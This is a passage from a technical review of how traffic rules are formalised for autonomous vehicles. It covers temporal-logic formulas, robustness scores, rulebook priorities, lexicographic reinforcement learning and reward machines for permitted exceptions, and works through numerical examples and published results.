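In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway rules into temporal logic. They collected the relevant statutes and court decisions, restated each rule in precise everyday language that a lawyer could check, defined basic conditions such as "is in the same lane", and combined these into formulas. They then evaluated the formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

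A speed limit makes a short formula. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, write it as

$$G_{[0,T]}\,\big(v(t) < v_{\max}\big)$$

where G means "at all times" and the brackets give the period, here the whole drive. The language is *signal temporal logic*, which their review found to be the preferred one for traffic rules. It handles measured quantities and real time, whereas the older linear temporal logic only deals with the order of events.

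A single speed limit does not capture German law, because drivers must also adapt to conditions. The speed rule by Maierhofer and colleagues requires a car to stay within four limits at once: the lane's speed limit, the highest speed at which the car can still avoid vehicles beyond its field of view, the maximum for its type of vehicle, and the highest speed from which it can comfortably react to traffic regulations.

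Their safe-distance rule has an "if … then" form:

$$G\,\big(\text{same lane} \,\land\, \text{ahead} \,\land\, \neg\,\text{recent cut-in} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{gap} > d_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". The rule requires the gap to exceed the safe distance if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and has not just cut in. After a cut-in, the car has a set time to restore the gap. Exceptions also fit naturally in the part before the arrow, as *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) suggests. Some rules depend on what happened earlier, and *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) includes a "since" operator for them.

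The law only requires a gap large enough to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. To check this, software needs a number. *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on using language models to choose driving manoeuvres, uses the following distance, written here with positive braking rates:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_{\text{ahead}}^2}{2b_{\text{ahead}}} + v\,t_d$$

The first term is the car's own braking distance, the second is that of the vehicle ahead, and the third is how far the car travels during its reaction time. The assumed braking rates affect which cars count as breaking the law, so a policy's compliance rate means little unless those rates are stated.

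### Robustness in numbers

*Robustness* is a signed number saying by how much a drive satisfies or violates such a formula. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes it as approximately the distance by which the recorded values could shift before the verdict changes. It is positive if the drive satisfies the rule and negative if it does not. Software computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

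| Part of the formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| v < L | L − v |
| not A | Robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two |
| A or B | The larger of the two |
| always A | The lowest value over the period |
| at some time A | The highest value over the period |
| if A then B | The larger of B's robustness and A's with its sign reversed |

If the car drives at 46, 49, 52 and 48 km/h at four moments on our road, where the limit is 50 km/h, the margins are 4, 1, −2 and 2 km/h. "Always" takes the lowest margin, so the drive has a robustness of −2 km/h, and the three lawful moments do not make up for the unlawful one.

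The four-part speed rule works the same way. On a foggy motorway, the lane limit might be 120 km/h, the field-of-view limit 90, the vehicle's own maximum 130 and the reaction limit 110. A car at 100 km/h has margins of 20, −10, 30 and 10, so its robustness is the smallest of these, −10 km/h, and it breaks the rule even though it is under the lane limit.

For the safe distance, let the car drive at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) behind one at 36 km/h (10 m/s). Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is half a second:

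$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{13.9^2}{16} - \frac{10^2}{16} + 13.9 \times 0.5 \approx 12.1 - 6.3 + 6.9 \approx 12.7 \text{ m}$$

The margin is about −2.7 m if the actual gap is 10 m and about +2.3 m if it is 15 m.

The "if" part can change this result. Suppose the vehicle ahead is leaving the lane and overlaps it by only 0.3 m. If the software measures "same lane" by that overlap, the condition's robustness is 0.3 m, and reversing the sign gives −0.3 m. The whole rule takes the larger of −0.3 and −2.7, so its score is −0.3 m. This follows from the definition, because a sideways shift of 0.3 m would end the breach, but it makes a dangerous gap look trivial.

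Robustness is also a poor reward when summed over time. Under a 50 km/h limit, a car that drives at 40 km/h for one minute and 60 km/h for the next has a total of zero, the same as a car that holds exactly 50 km/h throughout. A parked car scores best, with a margin of 50 km/h at every step. Capping the margin at zero solves both problems and turns it into the graded penalty min{L − v, 0}. Temporal logic therefore adds nothing new for a single speed limit, but it becomes useful when a rule has several conditions.

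### The minimum needs a common scale

If every rule has a robustness, the statement "the car obeys all of them" has one too, because "and" takes the smallest value:

$$\rho_{\text{all}} = \min\{\rho_{\text{speed}},\, \rho_{\text{distance}},\, \rho_{\text{yielding}}\}$$

This combined score is positive only if the car satisfies every rule, so a wide margin on one rule can't make up for breaking another. Of the usual ways to combine scores, it most directly addresses the lack of mechanisms for handling several laws at once, which was criticized in the 2024 review.

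Margins in km/h and metres can't be compared directly. Suppose the car is 5 km/h over the limit and 2.7 m too close. The speed breach is the larger number, but if speed is measured in metres per second, the excess is only 1.4 and the distance breach is larger. Changing the units would therefore change which rule training concentrates on.

Designers can divide each margin by a typical range, for instance 50 km/h and 50 m, which turns the two breaches into −0.10 and −0.05. The choice of range then works much like a weight in a sum, but it matters less in one respect, because no positive range can turn a breach into compliance. It changes only the order in which training addresses the breaches.

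Some conditions have no obvious margin. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) derives one from predictions. Software generates many possible short trajectories for the car, counts how often the condition keeps its present value, and rescales the result to a range from −1 to 1. Suppose "keeps a safe distance" is true now and stays true in 80% of the predicted moments, and that this share ranges from 40% to 100% across all cases where the condition is true. The robustness is then (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67. A statistical model learns to estimate these values, because generating trajectories takes too long during driving. Lin and colleagues report that an automated vehicle with this measure in its planner obeyed the rules more robustly than the human drivers in the recordings.

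These scores reflect how firmly a condition holds, not how much harm a breach would do. Speeding and failing to yield may both score −0.5 and be equally hard to correct, yet few people would call them equally serious. Deciding which rule should give way requires ranking the rules by priority.

The minimum has a second drawback: the policy learns only about whichever rule is currently worst. In the last of the four drives above, the car breaks all three rules and the minimum is −0.6. If the car widens its gap from 1.5 s to 1.9 s, the minimum is still −0.6, so the policy gets no credit for the improvement.

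A common remedy is a smooth approximation, which lets every rule have some influence:

$$\rho_{\text{smooth}} = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\sum_i e^{-k\rho_i}$$

With k = 5, widening the gap raises the score from −0.79 to −0.75. But the lawful drive, with a margin of 0.2 on every rule, scores −0.02, which wrongly marks it as a violation. With k = 10 it scores +0.09 and the sign is right again, though the other rules have less influence. Lin and colleagues call a measure *sound* if its sign always matches the verdict. This kind of smoothing can make the signal easier to learn from but the measure unsound.

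Adding the minimum to a progress term would again allow enough progress to outweigh the worst breach. A designer could prevent this by imposing a constraint that the minimum stay above zero at every step.

### A critic trained on German motorway rules

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses robustness as the training signal. Many reinforcement-learning methods train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future rewards. This method replaces the actor with a conventional motion planner, which generates candidate trajectories and chooses among them using the critic's estimate of future robustness.

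A planner looks only a short way ahead, so it may pick a trajectory that breaks no laws itself but leads to a violation right after it ends. A critic can in principle prevent this because it has learned what tends to follow. A car closing in on slower traffic could then change lanes or slow down before it becomes impossible to keep a safe distance.

The study covers three German motorway rules: keeping a safe distance, not driving faster than traffic in the lanes to the left, and obeying no-overtaking signs. The researchers used 100 scenarios from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, and added the no-overtaking signs by hand. They did not include the speed limit. They consider it simple enough for a direct penalty, and argue that yes-or-no scoring would not allow for reasonable deviations, such as briefly speeding to avoid an obstacle. Unlike yes-or-no scoring, robustness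 distinguishes a small excess from a large one, but its value is the same whether the car speeds to avoid an obstacle or to save time.

Training had a separate phase for each rule, and the critic learned some rules better than others. The paper evaluates the critic using maps of its estimates and *explained variance*, the share of the variation in actual outcomes that the estimates account for. The result was weak for the rule about faster traffic on the left, which has the most complicated formula of those discussed here. In the version by Maierhofer and colleagues, a car may pass on the right at slightly higher speed if traffic in the left lane is queued, slow-moving or congested. It may also do so across a broad lane marking or, in free-flowing traffic, from an access ramp. Each exception adds an "or" to the formula, and the robustness may be hard to predict because it can jump from one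 branch to another as traffic changes.

The study reports no violation rates, so it does not show that the planner broke fewer rules with the critic than without it. A direct test would run the same planner on the same scenarios with and without the critic and count the drives that satisfied all three rules. Repeating the test with the sum, the product and the minimum as the training signal would show whether the choice of formula matters as much in driving as in theory.

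## Ranking rules by priority

Suppose the car is driving at 50 km/h on our road when a crate falls off a lorry and lands 10 m ahead. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 12 m to stop, so if it stays in its lane it hits the crate at about 21 km/h. It can swerve into the empty oncoming lane, but only by crossing a solid line. Every option breaks a rule, so a mask that removed all rule-breaking actions would leave the car with no actions to choose from. Giving the rules equal priority could lead to a compromise that fully satisfies neither, as with the conflicting constraints described earlier.

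Most human drivers would cross the line, because they care more about avoiding a crash than about road markings. A priority ordering makes the software rank the two the same way, without specifying how many line crossings would be as bad as one crash.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used at the time. A *rule* is a function that gives every possible drive a violation score, which is zero if the drive complies and grows with the severity of the breach. The score could be a robustness value with its sign reversed and any negative result set to zero. A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with an order of priority, in which two rules may have the same rank or be unranked against each other.

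The rulebook then ranks whole drives. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

Drive x may do worse than drive y on a rule only if it does better on a more important rule. No drive is forbidden outright, because the car still has to choose when all its options are bad.

In the crate example, the rule against collisions ranks highest. Below it are the rule against crossing the line and the rule to pass obstacles with at least 0.5 m to spare, which are not ranked against each other.

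| Drive | Collision | Over the line | Missing clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 21 km/h | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| Narrow swerve | 0 | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| Wide swerve | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 m |

Both swerves rank above braking because they do better on the collision rule, which has priority over the line rule, even though they do worse on the line rule. The wide swerve does worse than the narrow one on the line rule but better on clearance. Neither of those two rules has priority over the other, so neither swerve ranks higher. If a designer puts clearance above the line rule, the order becomes wide swerve, narrow swerve, braking. If the designer puts the line rule above clearance, the order becomes narrow swerve, wide swerve, braking.

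Censi and colleagues treat such gaps as an advantage because a regulator could set the few priorities that matter to the public and let each manufacturer fill in the rest. Adding a priority between two unranked rules never reverses an existing preference, but adding a new rule can, unless it goes below all the others. A designer who added a speed limit at the bottom of a rulebook that already contained a rule for progress would rank obeying it below arriving early.

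Some rankings are ethically contentious. In one experiment, nuTonomy's planner received input showing two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), one in each lane and both approaching slowly. The car could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted alike, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane, even though the impact would be faster. Censi and colleagues argue that such priorities should come from public debate and regulation, not from engineers.

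### Where the speed limit ranks

A rulebook needs a way to measure speeding, because a high-priority rule may sometimes require a car to speed. Censi and colleagues reject giving every violation a score of 1, since that would create no incentive to keep the excess small when a car has to exceed the limit. They suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess.

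The product also has a flaw. Suppose a car exceeds a 45 km/h limit for ten seconds, nine of them at 46 km/h and one at 65 km/h. Its score is 10 × 20 = 200, the same as if it had driven at 65 km/h for all ten seconds. Once the car has reached 65 km/h, slowing down improves its score only if it gets back within the limit. The excess-distance cost from the section on constrained training avoids this problem.

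The speed limit tends to rank low. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested against human opinion a rulebook of 14 rules that puts collisions at the top and the speed limit near the bottom. A low rank lets the car speed only when every option within the limit would break a more important rule, or break it more severely than speeding would.

The most important choice is whether to rank the speed limit above progress. If it ranks higher, no amount of saved time can justify speeding. A fixed penalty can't guarantee this, because a large enough progress reward would outweigh it. Censi and colleagues' example of an autonomous taxi ranks human safety highest and comfort and progress lowest.

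Rules become harder to rank as their number grows. In 2019, nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen priority groups. Comparing every pair among 200 rules would require 19,900 decisions, so grouping them saves a lot of work.

### Searching for the least violation

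A rulebook can be used to compare two drives, but it doesn't provide a way to find a good one. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) group the rules into classes and rank all the classes by priority. Their software first searches for a drive that obeys every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest class, then the next class up alone, then both together, and so on until it finds a combination that works. It may have to try as many as eight combinations with three classes, or 4,096 with twelve.

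The search uses a conventional controller rather than a learned policy. The controller treats rules that have not been relaxed as hard constraints, using the control barrier functions introduced earlier. It minimises the sum of squared violations of the relaxed rules, with larger weights for higher classes, plus the effort of steering and changing speed. Because of this weighting, if two classes are relaxed together, a large improvement on the lower one can outweigh a small breach of the higher one.

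In one test, the car had to pass two parked vehicles and two pedestrians while another vehicle moved nearby. It could not keep every required distance without dropping below the minimum speed, the lowest-ranked rule. When only that rule was relaxed, its violation was 0.646 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the lane-keeping rule was also relaxed, the minimum-speed violation fell to 0.111, but the lane-keeping violation was 0.124. Under the ranking, the first drive is better, even though the second is faster and leaves its lane only slightly.

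Xiao and colleagues also use the ranking to judge finished drives. A drive fails if the software can find a better one, however small the improvement. But they compare drives only by the highest-ranked class of rules that each one violates. If two drives cross a line equally far and only one also breaks a lower-ranked speed limit, the two count as equal. Under Censi and colleagues' definition, the speeding drive would rank lower.

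Their measure of speeding also depends on the length of the drive, because it averages the squared excess speed over the whole drive before taking the square root. Driving at 60 km/h for ten seconds on a 50 km/h road scores half as much in a 160-second drive as in a 40-second one. Someone comparing drives of different lengths would have to correct for this.

### What people prefer

Helou and colleagues asked 65 people with driving experience in North America to watch pairs of simulated drives through the same scene and choose the more reasonable one. The participants made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenes. Experts had written the rulebook without seeing these data.

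The rulebook's verdict matched the crowd's on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. It could not rank 118 pairs, mostly because the drives broke unranked rules about keeping clear of vehicles to the left and right. With a small decision tree to settle those cases, its accuracy was 78.4%. Logistic regression, which learns one weight per rule from the data, reached 79.1%, and a random forest, which is less transparent, reached 82.3%. The median participant agreed with the crowd's verdict 84.1% of the time, so the hand-written ranking was not far behind human judges.

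The models also made different kinds of errors. In one pair of drives, the car hit a pedestrian in one and another vehicle in the other. Logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the drive that hit the pedestrian as better, although 29 of 34 participants chose the other drive. The rulebook cannot produce this error because its top rule protects pedestrians.

Another pair shows a drawback of ranking rules strictly. One drive passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, and the other briefly strayed a little onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks staying on the correct side above keeping clearance, so the close pass scored better, but all 14 participants preferred the other drive. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of a higher-ranked rule that fall below a threshold, which could be learned from data.

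These results provide little evidence about the speed limit. Helou and colleagues note that people find it hard to judge speed from a simulation. Their scenes also had no traffic lights, stop signs or cyclists, and the other road users did not react to the car.

### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

When every rule has its own place in the order, a rulebook is a *lexicographic ordering*, named after the order of words in a dictionary. The second letters of two words affect their order only if the first letters are the same. Likewise, a lower rule matters only among options that are equally good on every higher rule.

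A learned policy rarely finds two options exactly equal, because it works with estimates. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add thresholds, which specify how far below the best an action may score and still count as good enough. They rank four objectives:

1. **Lane changes.** A fixed rule removes impossible changes, such as moving left where there is no left lane, and changes inside an intersection.
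2. **Safety.** The car loses 1 point for a collision, or when it is less than three seconds from one and getting closer.
3. **Traffic rules.** It loses 1 point for failing to yield, up to 1 for being in the wrong lane for its route, and 0.02 for failing to proceed when it has the right of way.
4. **Comfort and speed.** A fixed rule prefers accelerating until the car reaches the speed limit, and avoids harsh actions and lane changes.

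Separate neural networks learn the second and third objectives. Each estimates the future reward of every action for its own objective, usually written Q. The software starts with all the actions that the first rule allows, then keeps those that satisfy

$$Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_i(s,a') + \tau_i$$

where τ is a negative number and the maximum covers only the actions still available. The remaining actions pass to the next objective.

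In a made-up example, a car driving below the speed limit has three possible actions. The fastest remaining action scores highest on the comfort objective.

| Action | Safety estimate | Traffic-rule estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Hold speed | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Accelerate | −0.45 | −0.01 |

With τ at −0.2, as in Li and Czarnecki's training, an action needs a safety estimate of at least −0.22. This rules out accelerating, although it scores best on both later objectives. Braking and holding speed also pass the traffic-rule test, and the car holds speed because that scores better on the last objective. If the safety threshold were −0.05, only braking would remain, and if it were −0.5, the car would accelerate.

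The choice of threshold therefore affects safety, because a threshold that is too loose lets dangerous actions through. If it is too tight, small errors in the safety estimate decide every action and the lower objectives have no influence. Li and Czarnecki adjusted the threshold by hand after training, using the training scenes, before testing the policy.

Small permitted losses also add up, because the threshold applies again at every step. Li and Czarnecki show that the total loss on an objective stays below |τ|/(1 − γ). With τ at −0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is 20 points. The penalty for a collision is 1, so the bound cannot rule out a crash.

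*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) ranks safety above speed and sets the threshold at a fraction of the best action's estimated score. If the best action scores 10 and the fraction is 0.9, any action that scores at least 9 passes. The tolerance shrinks as the best score approaches zero, and when the scores are negative, the multiplier has to be above 1, or even the best action fails. A designer would have to tune this version to the scale of the reward as well.

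Li and Czarnecki trained their policies in the traffic simulator SUMO, at an intersection where a minor road crosses a major one. They tested each policy on 1,000 random drives after up to 30 hours of training.

| Policy | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turning-lane violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked objectives | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked objectives, with a safety estimate for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

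The ranked policies did much better than the weighted-sum policy, but the ranking may not be the only reason. The ranked approach also split the task into smaller problems and used fixed rules for two of them, while the weighted-sum policy had to learn everything from one number. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights without a significant improvement, and acknowledge that good weights might exist but be hard to find. The drop from 10.9% to 3.6% comes from the better safety estimate, since both policies use the same ranking.

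They do not report speeding. The fixed rule in the last objective should keep the car within the limit whenever the higher objectives leave it a lawful action. If they do not, they override the limit. This resembles the exception that Jaeger and colleagues want for avoiding collisions, but here a larger reward for progress cannot widen it. A badly estimated safety score could still cause the car to exceed the limit.

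### When weights can reproduce a ranking

Since most reinforcement-learning software expects a single reward, designers often try to express priorities as weights. Number the rules from the most important down, and let each violation range from 0 to 1. A weighted sum always respects the ranking if the smallest possible breach of a rule costs more than the largest possible breach of all lower rules together:

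$$w_i\,\delta_i > \sum_{j>i} w_j$$

Here δ is the smallest difference between two possible violations of rule i.

If each rule can only be kept or broken, δ is 1. Weights of 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and so on then work, because the weights after the first add up to less than a third. Halving the weight at each level is just enough for any finite number of rules.

Weights are harder to choose when violations are graded. Suppose one drive breaks the first rule by 0.1 and another breaks the second by 0.5. With the same weights, the first drive loses 0.1 points and the second loses 0.125, so the first scores better even though it breaks the more important rule. If software records violations in steps of 0.01, each weight has to be more than 100 times the sum of those below it. With four levels, the top weight must then be about a million times the lowest. With a dozen levels, the number of groups in Censi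 and colleagues' estimate, it must be about 10²² times the lowest, while ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits.

If violations can take any real value, δ shrinks to zero, so no finite weights suffice. No other single score can reproduce the ranking either. For each possible violation of the first rule, the scores of a drive that keeps the second rule and one that fully breaks it would be the endpoints of an interval. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there would be as many intervals as real numbers, and there are fewer fractions than real numbers, so no such score can exist.

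Longer drives make the requirement stricter, even for rules that are simply kept or broken. A drive along our road lasts 720 steps, so the higher weight must be more than 720 times the lower if one step of breaking the higher rule is to be penalized more than breaking the lower rule for the whole drive. Discounting also raises the required ratio, because with γ at 0.99 the higher weight has to be over 400 times as large to stop the policy from accepting a breach one minute later in exchange for a small immediate gain.

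Weights are adequate when a planner compares a fixed list of short trajectories, because some set of weights will always reproduce the ranking for that list. The same weights may fail for a trajectory that is not on the list.

### A rulebook turned into a sum

The 2025 reward by Abouelazm and colleagues shows what can happen when a designer converts a ranking to weights. Its objectives form a hierarchy based on rulebooks, but the formula adds the levels together:

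$$r = r_{L_0} + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \beta^{\,i-1}\, r_{L_i}, \qquad \beta = 0.25$$

Level 0 is −1 if the car is breaking a traffic rule and 0 otherwise. Level 1 rewards progress with up to 1 point per step, reached at the top speed of 6 m/s, and includes a risk term that deducts up to 1 point for being too close to other road users. Level 2 deducts points for leaving the lane centre or departing from a desired speed of 4 m/s, and level 3 deducts points for discomfort. A collision, leaving the road or reaching the goal ends the drive and replaces the sum with a much larger reward or penalty.

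The formula gives level 1 a weight of 1, and level 0 also enters with a weight of 1. Full progress therefore cancels a breach exactly. For a car in the middle of its lane, at a steady speed and with nobody nearby, the rewards per step are:

| Step | Progress | Traffic rules | Desired speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful at 4 m/s | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Unlawful at 4 m/s | 0.67 | −1 | 0 | −0.33 |
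| Unlawful at 6 m/s | 1 | −1 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Lawful, standing still | 0 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

This is less serious for speeding than it looks, because a car that obeys the limit also earns points for progress. With a limit of 4 m/s, a car driving at 6 m/s earns 0.33 more points for progress but loses 1 point for breaking the limit, so it earns the most by obeying the limit.

The problem arises when obeying the rule means standing still. In the last two rows, breaking a rule at full speed earns more per step than waiting lawfully. At a red light, the car loses 0.125 points for every step it waits. It earns the same total progress reward on a fixed route whether or not it waits, so without discounting it gains by running the light if the wait would last more than eight times as long as the breach. If the simulator counted the breach for one second, the car would gain by running the light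 whenever the wait exceeded eight seconds, provided that no collision was expected.

Extending the paper's formula to level 0 would give traffic rules a weight of β⁻¹, or 4. The lower levels together can change the reward by only about 2.3 points, so they could not outweigh a breach in a single step. They still could over time, but only if the wait at the red light were 32 times as long as the breach. Another weakness of the flat −1 is that it does not grow with the number of rules broken, so a car that is already speeding receives no further penalty for running a red light.

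Abouelazm and colleagues trained their policies at seven intersections without traffic lights in CARLA and tested them at three others, so the red-light problem could not arise. They compared the full reward with versions that lacked some of its levels, and report that it lowered collision rates by 21% on average. This matches a mean fall of 21 percentage points against the version without the risk term:

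| Traffic density | Collisions without the risk term | Collisions with it | Off-road without | Off-road with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Collisions fell by about 42% in relative terms. But cars left the road more often, so the share of drives that ended in either failure fell by only about 11 or 12 percentage points. Abouelazm and colleagues call the extra departures a necessary trade-off for keeping a safe distance from other vehicles.

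The experiment tests the risk term but not the ranking, because every version included the same traffic-rule penalty and the same weights for the levels it used, and no version used a strict order. The tests also did not measure speeding. The cars averaged between 2.4 and 3.5 m/s (9 to 13 km/h), so an ordinary urban speed limit would hardly have constrained them.

### The parked car

Abouelazm and colleagues note that rulebooks often rank progress last, but they move it up the hierarchy. They argue that if progress has the lowest weight, the policy may learn to stay still, because a stationary car breaks no speed limit, crosses no line and runs into nobody.

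That argument applies to weights more than to rankings. In a weighted sum, larger terms can obscure a small progress term during training. In a lexicographic ordering, progress determines the choice whenever the higher objectives are tied. On an empty road, a car at 50 km/h and a parked car both comply with every rule, so the moving car ranks higher. Li and Czarnecki's ranked policies learned to drive, whereas the one trained on a weighted sum for a time stopped abruptly in the middle of the road until traffic cleared.

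The objection is harder to answer when the top rule concerns the risk of a collision instead of actual collisions. Driving always carries some risk, so a strict ranking would put parking above driving even if the risk were one in a billion. Thresholds solve this by treating small differences in risk as ties. The designer then has to decide how much risk to ignore, which is much the same question as how heavily to penalise a crash.

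A car can also get stuck when every way forward breaks a higher rule. In another test by Xiao and colleagues, a pedestrian got out of a parked vehicle and the car stopped behind it. Stopping was correct under their ranking because it broke only the minimum-speed rule, which ranked lowest. They thought this might be undesirable, so they in effect overrode their ranking by also relaxing the lane-keeping rule, and the car then drove around the vehicle.

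Censi and colleagues instead add a rule against being blocked and rank it above lane keeping, so that the car crosses the line rather than waiting indefinitely behind an obstacle. Germany's rule for driverless cars implies the opposite order, since the car must stop and let the technical supervisor decide. Swapping the two rules in a rulebook changes one policy into the other.

The new rule has to measure whether the car is stuck, because a rule that minimised travel time and ranked above the speed limit would make the car speed on every clear road.

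## Encoding permitted exceptions to traffic rules

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a car's lane beside a solid line and will not move for another minute. Passing it would put the car over the line for five seconds. On another road, a car has five clear kilometres ahead and could save a minute by driving at 60 km/h instead of the permitted 50. The reward deducts 1 point for each second of the trip, 6 points for each second over a solid line, and 0.01 points per second for each km/h above the limit. Each breach would add 30 points in penalties but avoid about 60 in time deductions, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to commit both.

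British rules treat the two cases very differently. The Highway Code's exception for stationary vehicles covers the first breach if the road is clear, but nothing excuses speeding to save time. A penalty blurs three kinds of breach:

- **Allowed.** The law makes an exception for the situation, as it does for the stopped lorry.
- **Forced.** Every option breaks some rule, as when the crate fell 10 m ahead of the car.
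- **Profitable.** The car has a lawful option but earns more by breaking the rule.

If a designer raised only the speeding penalty, the car might still cross the same line to overtake a lorry moving at 40 km/h, which the exception for stationary vehicles does not cover. A line penalty high enough to prevent that would also keep the car behind the broken-down lorry. It could even lead to a crash because, as Abouelazm and colleagues point out, a blocked car that loses points for waiting may lose fewer by hitting the obstacle.

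### Four ways to write an exception

The most direct way is to put a condition into the rule. In temporal logic, this could be

$$G\,\big(\text{over the line} \Rightarrow \text{lane blocked} \land \text{oncoming lane clear}\big)$$

An allowed crossing then incurs no penalty. However, a simple test for "lane blocked" fails halfway through the manoeuvre, because the road ahead is clear once the car is alongside the lorry. The designer has to count an obstacle beside the car too, or make the rule depend on earlier states as well as the current one.

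A priority order needs no list of circumstances, because the rule against crossing a line gives way whenever it conflicts with a higher-ranked rule. This suits breaches forced by such a conflict, but is less suited to breaches the law allows, because the ranking reflects the designer's priorities rather than what the law permits.

A context-dependent weight multiplies the penalty by a factor, ρ, in stated circumstances. If ρ is 0.1, the penalty for passing the lorry is 3 points instead of 30. The remaining penalty encourages the car to return to its lane promptly.

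The last method is a *reward machine*, which is always in one of a few states and changes state when specified events occur. Yan and colleagues define it by a set of states, a starting state and two functions, one for the next state and one for the reward:

$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, \sigma_t), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_t, \sigma_t)$$

Here u is the machine's state and σ is the list of statements that are true at that moment, such as "lane blocked". The same action can therefore earn different rewards depending on what happened earlier.

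*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example in which a car must stop at intersections on an ordinary road but must not stop at them on a priority road. The reward machine's state records which type of road the car is on. The policy also needs this state as an input, because otherwise it could not distinguish between situations that produce identical observations but earn different rewards.

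Encoding an exception with conditions, weights or state machines leaves the usual penalty in place outside the exception. An agent can therefore still gain reward by breaking the rule if that penalty is too small. Only a priority order avoids this, provided the rule ranks above progress.

### A reward machine for the blocked lane

A machine for our lorry could have four states. In each state, the car also receives its normal progress reward and the normal penalties for speeding and collisions.

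| State | Reward per step over the line | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1 | A stationary obstacle is within 30 m, and no queue or red light explains it: go to Blocked |
| Blocked | −1 | The oncoming lane is clear for 105 m: go to Passing. The obstacle moves off: go to Normal |
| Passing | 0 | The car is 5 m past the obstacle: go to Returning. An oncoming vehicle appears before the car draws level: go to Blocked |
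| Returning | 0 for two seconds, then −1 | The car is fully back in its lane: go to Normal |

The 105 m is the sum of the distances the two cars travel during the manoeuvre. If the car travels 30 m over the line at 20 km/h, it takes 5.4 seconds, and an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 75 m in that time. A designer would add a margin to the total.

With steps of 0.1 s, the ordinary rule would deduct 54 points for this pass. The machine deducts nothing, but a car that takes five seconds to return to its lane loses 30 points. The two-second timer is needed because, if the Returning state only applied a low penalty rate, the car could keep driving in the oncoming lane at that rate indefinitely. The car that would save a minute by speeding stays in the Normal state throughout, so its penalty is not reduced.

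Designers can check such a machine before training. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses UPPAAL, a program that searches the states a model can reach, to verify that a similar reward automaton changes state when it should. A designer could use the same method to verify that the machine described here enters Passing only from Blocked. The paper's automaton has no exception for passing an obstacle. When an obstacle comes closer than a threshold, the safety reward falls and the other rewards stop rising, so a car could lose reward the whole time it is squeezing past a lorry.

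The machine by Yan and colleagues does not include permitted exceptions either. Its four states combine keeping or changing lane with safe or unsafe distances. The reward is the car's speed divided by a desired speed in the safe states, and zero in the unsafe ones. The state depends only on present conditions, so the machine does not use the memory needed to track a half-finished manoeuvre.

Language models can also draft the automaton. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the draft specifies which sequences of events may earn the learning algorithm a reward. The example is a car on American roads that must turn right on green when no car is on its left and no pedestrian is on its right. Those conditions leave out turning right on red, which most US states allow after a stop, so someone still has to check the draft for missing exceptions.

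### The Karlsruhe experiments

In *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Qin (2023) trained a policy to leave its lane when an obstacle blocked it. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) published a shorter account in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*. Abouelazm and Zöllner, who co-wrote that paper, also wrote the 2024 review. The review reports that none of the papers it covered adapted the reward to the driving context, although their own group had already built a system that did.

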